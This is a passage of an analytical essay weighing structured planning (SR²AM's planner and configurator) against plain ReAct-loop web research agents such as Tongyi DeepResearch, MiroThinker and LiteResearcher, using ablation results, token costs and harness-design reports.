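The last row comes closest to testing the whole structure. Because Deng and colleagues attached their plans to the end of the teacher's reasoning, leaving them out removes only the written plans and the decisions about when to write them. The model trained without the plans scored 1.3 points lower. This comparison is better controlled than the 8-billion-parameter one, in which the ordinary model apparently had no imitation stage.

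We would expect a small gap, because the annotator derived each plan from reasoning the teacher had already written. The ordinary examples therefore contained much of the same planning in looser form. The test measures how much it helps to restate that planning in a fixed format, and after imitation training the benefit is close to zero.

### What the structure costs

The best measured benefit of having a configurator in SR²AM is that it saves tokens compared with planning on every turn. The model that could skip plans wrote 526 fewer reasoning tokens per run, or about 10%, with no loss of accuracy.

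However, the full structure used 1,081 more tokens than ordinary reasoning, an increase of 28%. If the gain of 1.3 points is real, each extra correct answer took about 83,000 reasoning tokens, compared with about 5,900 per correct answer for the ordinary model. A configurator that skips some plans reduces the tokens used for planning, but the agent still has to benefit from the plans it writes.

Deng and colleagues argue that the structured model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which could justify using it despite its drawbacks. At 30 billion parameters, they gave only the structured model the 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the argument is untested at that size, and the ordinary model might have gained as much.

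### The case for the plain loop

Developers of plain-loop agents agree that planning matters, but they expect a model to plan within its ordinary reasoning and hand-built parts to limit stronger models.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab chose the plain ReAct loop, citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human-designed knowledge. The report therefore argues that rigid agent frameworks "risk becoming obsolete" as models improve.

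Some results from other agents fit this prediction. PL-Search's planning and Seer's simulated look-ahead both helped large models less than small ones. But almost any aid helps a weak model more than a strong one, so smaller gains don't show that structure becomes harmful.

*MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent that relies on long runs. It can make up to 600 tool calls on one task, using a single ReAct loop and a context of 256,000 tokens. To fit so many calls, the harness keeps all of the model's reasoning and actions but only the latest tool results. On turn $t$, the model sees the result $o_i$ of an earlier turn only if

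$$i \ge t - K.$$

With $K = 5$, the value in a later version, the model on turn 40 sees the results from turns 35 to 39 and everything it has written since turn 1, including any plan. The MiroMind team, which built the agent, reports no loss of performance from dropping the older results.

LiteResearcher, built by Qu and colleagues, is the smallest of these agents, with 4 billion parameters and only two tools, search and page reading. It first learned to imitate runs by Tongyi DeepResearch and scored 55.6% on GAIA, well below its teacher's 70.9%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 71.3%. During training, the agent made 73.2 million tool calls to a local copy of about 32 million web pages. The same calls to commercial services would have cost between \$59,000 and \$243,000.

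As training went on, LiteResearcher opened more pages, sent more queries per call and wrote more separate passages of reasoning per run. Qu and colleagues say that long-horizon planning became the dominant mode. Their evidence is the number of reasoning passages, but that number rises with the length of a run whether or not the agent plans. Their criticism of "over-engineered" reasoning structures is about how other researchers generate training questions, not about planners.

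One of their printed runs suggests what a plain loop can miss. A BrowseComp question asked for an author who fitted six clues, including a recurring nightmare about a wolf creature. At the start, the agent called the nightmare the most distinctive clue and "a good anchor", but searched for the more common clues first. It ruled out more than 20 people, such as Stephen King and J.K. Rowling, before it searched for the nightmare at step 113 of 140. That search led to an interview with Melissa Marr, the correct answer.

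In the Ring-Road run, by contrast, the critique moved the rarest clue to the front of the plan, and SR²AM searched for it on turn 2. The two runs were on different questions, so they are only an illustration. Still, a written plan ought to help an agent keep a good idea until it is useful.

### Plain loops that learned to plan

None of these developers left planning to emerge on its own. Tongyi DeepResearch has a *mid-training* stage, between general training and fine-tuning for the task, in which the model learns from generated examples of breaking a question down and choosing the first action. Tongyi Lab reports that accuracy at this kind of planning correlates strongly with success on the whole task. Other examples teach the model to choose from a list of possible actions at a step. LiteResearcher learned from Tongyi DeepResearch's runs, so it probably inherited some of these habits.

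Tongyi DeepResearch can also run in a more structured mode, where its input is the question, a running report, and its latest action and result. It must rewrite the report on every turn. The report serves much the same purpose as the "current state" field in one of SR²AM's plans, but no configurator decides when to update it.

The mixture of views is even clearer in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026). In one training stage, the MiroMind team pairs a preferred run with a rejected one, ranking them by whether the answer is correct. The team does not reward a set plan length or reasoning template because such rules can bias the agent and make it generalise less well. Yet a preferred run must also contain "an explicit planning process". In mid-training, the model writes a structured plan and its first tool call from the question alone, and a judge rejects plans that copy the question, guess the answer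 too early or search too narrowly.

The 30-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker-1.7 scored 16.7% higher on average than version 1.5 over five benchmarks and took about 43% fewer rounds. MiroMind credits the mid-training stage, but the team also changed how it generated questions, so how much of the gain came from planning is unknown. Still, the result shows that a plain loop can become more accurate while taking fewer rounds.

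The team then added a separate critic. MiroThinker-H1 has a local verifier that checks individual steps and a global verifier that checks the evidence for the final answer. On 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed, the local verifier alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. Choosing questions that one agent fails tends to exaggerate the other agent's advantage, so the benefit on ordinary questions is probably smaller. On all of BrowseComp, the complete system scored 88.2% against 74.0% for MiroThinker-1.7, at a setting that used 64 times the base amount of computation. A separate critic can therefore add a lot to a strong plain loop if the developer is willing to use the extra computation.

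These agents support a moderate version of the plain-loop argument. Their developers explicitly teach the model to plan during training, then let it decide how to use planning during a run. None of the developers compared their loop with a matched agent that has a planner and a configurator, so the high scores don't show that adding those parts would make the agents worse.

### Taking scaffolding away

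Coding agents provide more direct evidence that structure can become a hindrance. Anthropic once gave its agent Claude Code a to-do list and had the harness remind the model of its goal every five turns. As the models improved, the reminders made Claude treat the list as fixed when it should have changed course. Anthropic replaced the list with a task tool, which lets the model change or delete tasks and lets several cooperating agents share them.

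This replaced one form of written plan with a more flexible one. A reminder on a fixed schedule had got in the way, and Deng and colleagues also object to fixed schedules. The case therefore supports letting the model decide when to revise its plan. That decision is a configurator's job, though Anthropic did not use a separate configurator.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as the model improves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example unrelated to planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness reset the context. The assumption that the model needed these resets became outdated with Claude Opus 4.5.

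Anthropic has also added parts, and in March 2026 it described a system with separate planning, generating and evaluating agents for coding sessions lasting several hours. Its experience suggests testing each part again with every new model, but doesn't show that all such parts eventually become useless. Coding also differs from web search because a coding agent can often run its program to see whether it works.

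### Tokens, stability and readable plans

SR²AM reasons more briefly than rivals of its size, which is Deng and colleagues' main reply to the plain-loop view, but their removal tests suggest that the configurator didn't cause the difference. In those tests, the model that imitated DeepSeek-V3.2's ordinary reasoning wrote only 3,844 tokens, 66% fewer than MiroThinker-v1.5 and 48% fewer than Tongyi DeepResearch. These comparisons mix results from a sample of questions with results from the full benchmarks, but SR²AM's own token counts on the two sets are within 2% of each other. Much of the brevity probably came from the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the added plans offset part of the saving.

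The ordinary model might have become wordier during reinforcement learning. Tongyi Lab found that its agent's responses grew steadily longer in a training run with a 64,000-token limit. SR²AM's reasoning also grew, by 10%, and only a matched run could show which model's output would grow faster. The saving over MiroThinker may also be out of date. Version 1.7 uses 43% fewer rounds than version 1.5. If it uses as many tokens per round, its total would be about 6,400 tokens instead of 11,295, not far above SR²AM's 5,518.

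The claim that structure makes reinforcement learning steadier has less support, mainly from the 8-billion-parameter comparison, in which the ordinary model's accuracy fell as more of its runs overflowed. Plain loops can train steadily when they have enough tokens and suitable questions. Qu and colleagues report more than 700 steps of stable improvement with LiteResearcher, whose responses could be 32,000 tokens long at first and longer in later stages. Tongyi DeepResearch's reward kept rising while its entropy levelled off. Tongyi Lab credits this to its training environment and to changes to the algorithm, such as leaving out some failed runs that had hit a length limit.

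Context overflow is still a problem for plain loops at test time, but it has remedies other than planning. LiteResearcher scored 20.3% on a sample of BrowseComp with a 128,000-token context, and 27.5% when the harness summarised earlier steps each time the context reached 64,000 tokens.

The remaining advantage of a separate plan is that it is easy to find, whether or not it improves accuracy. When SR²AM writes a plan, it uses labelled fields in a known place before the tool call. A harness could pause there and ask a person to approve or change the plan, and researchers can count and compare plans across thousands of runs, as Deng and colleagues did. Plain-loop agents also write out their reasoning, but someone would have to find the plan in it.

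Editing a plan is useful only if the agent then follows it. The trained Crafter agents followed human-written plans, but nobody has tested whether SR²AM follows edited ones. For now, about 1,100 extra tokens per question give a clearer record of what the agent intends, and possibly a small gain in accuracy that the tests were too small to confirm.
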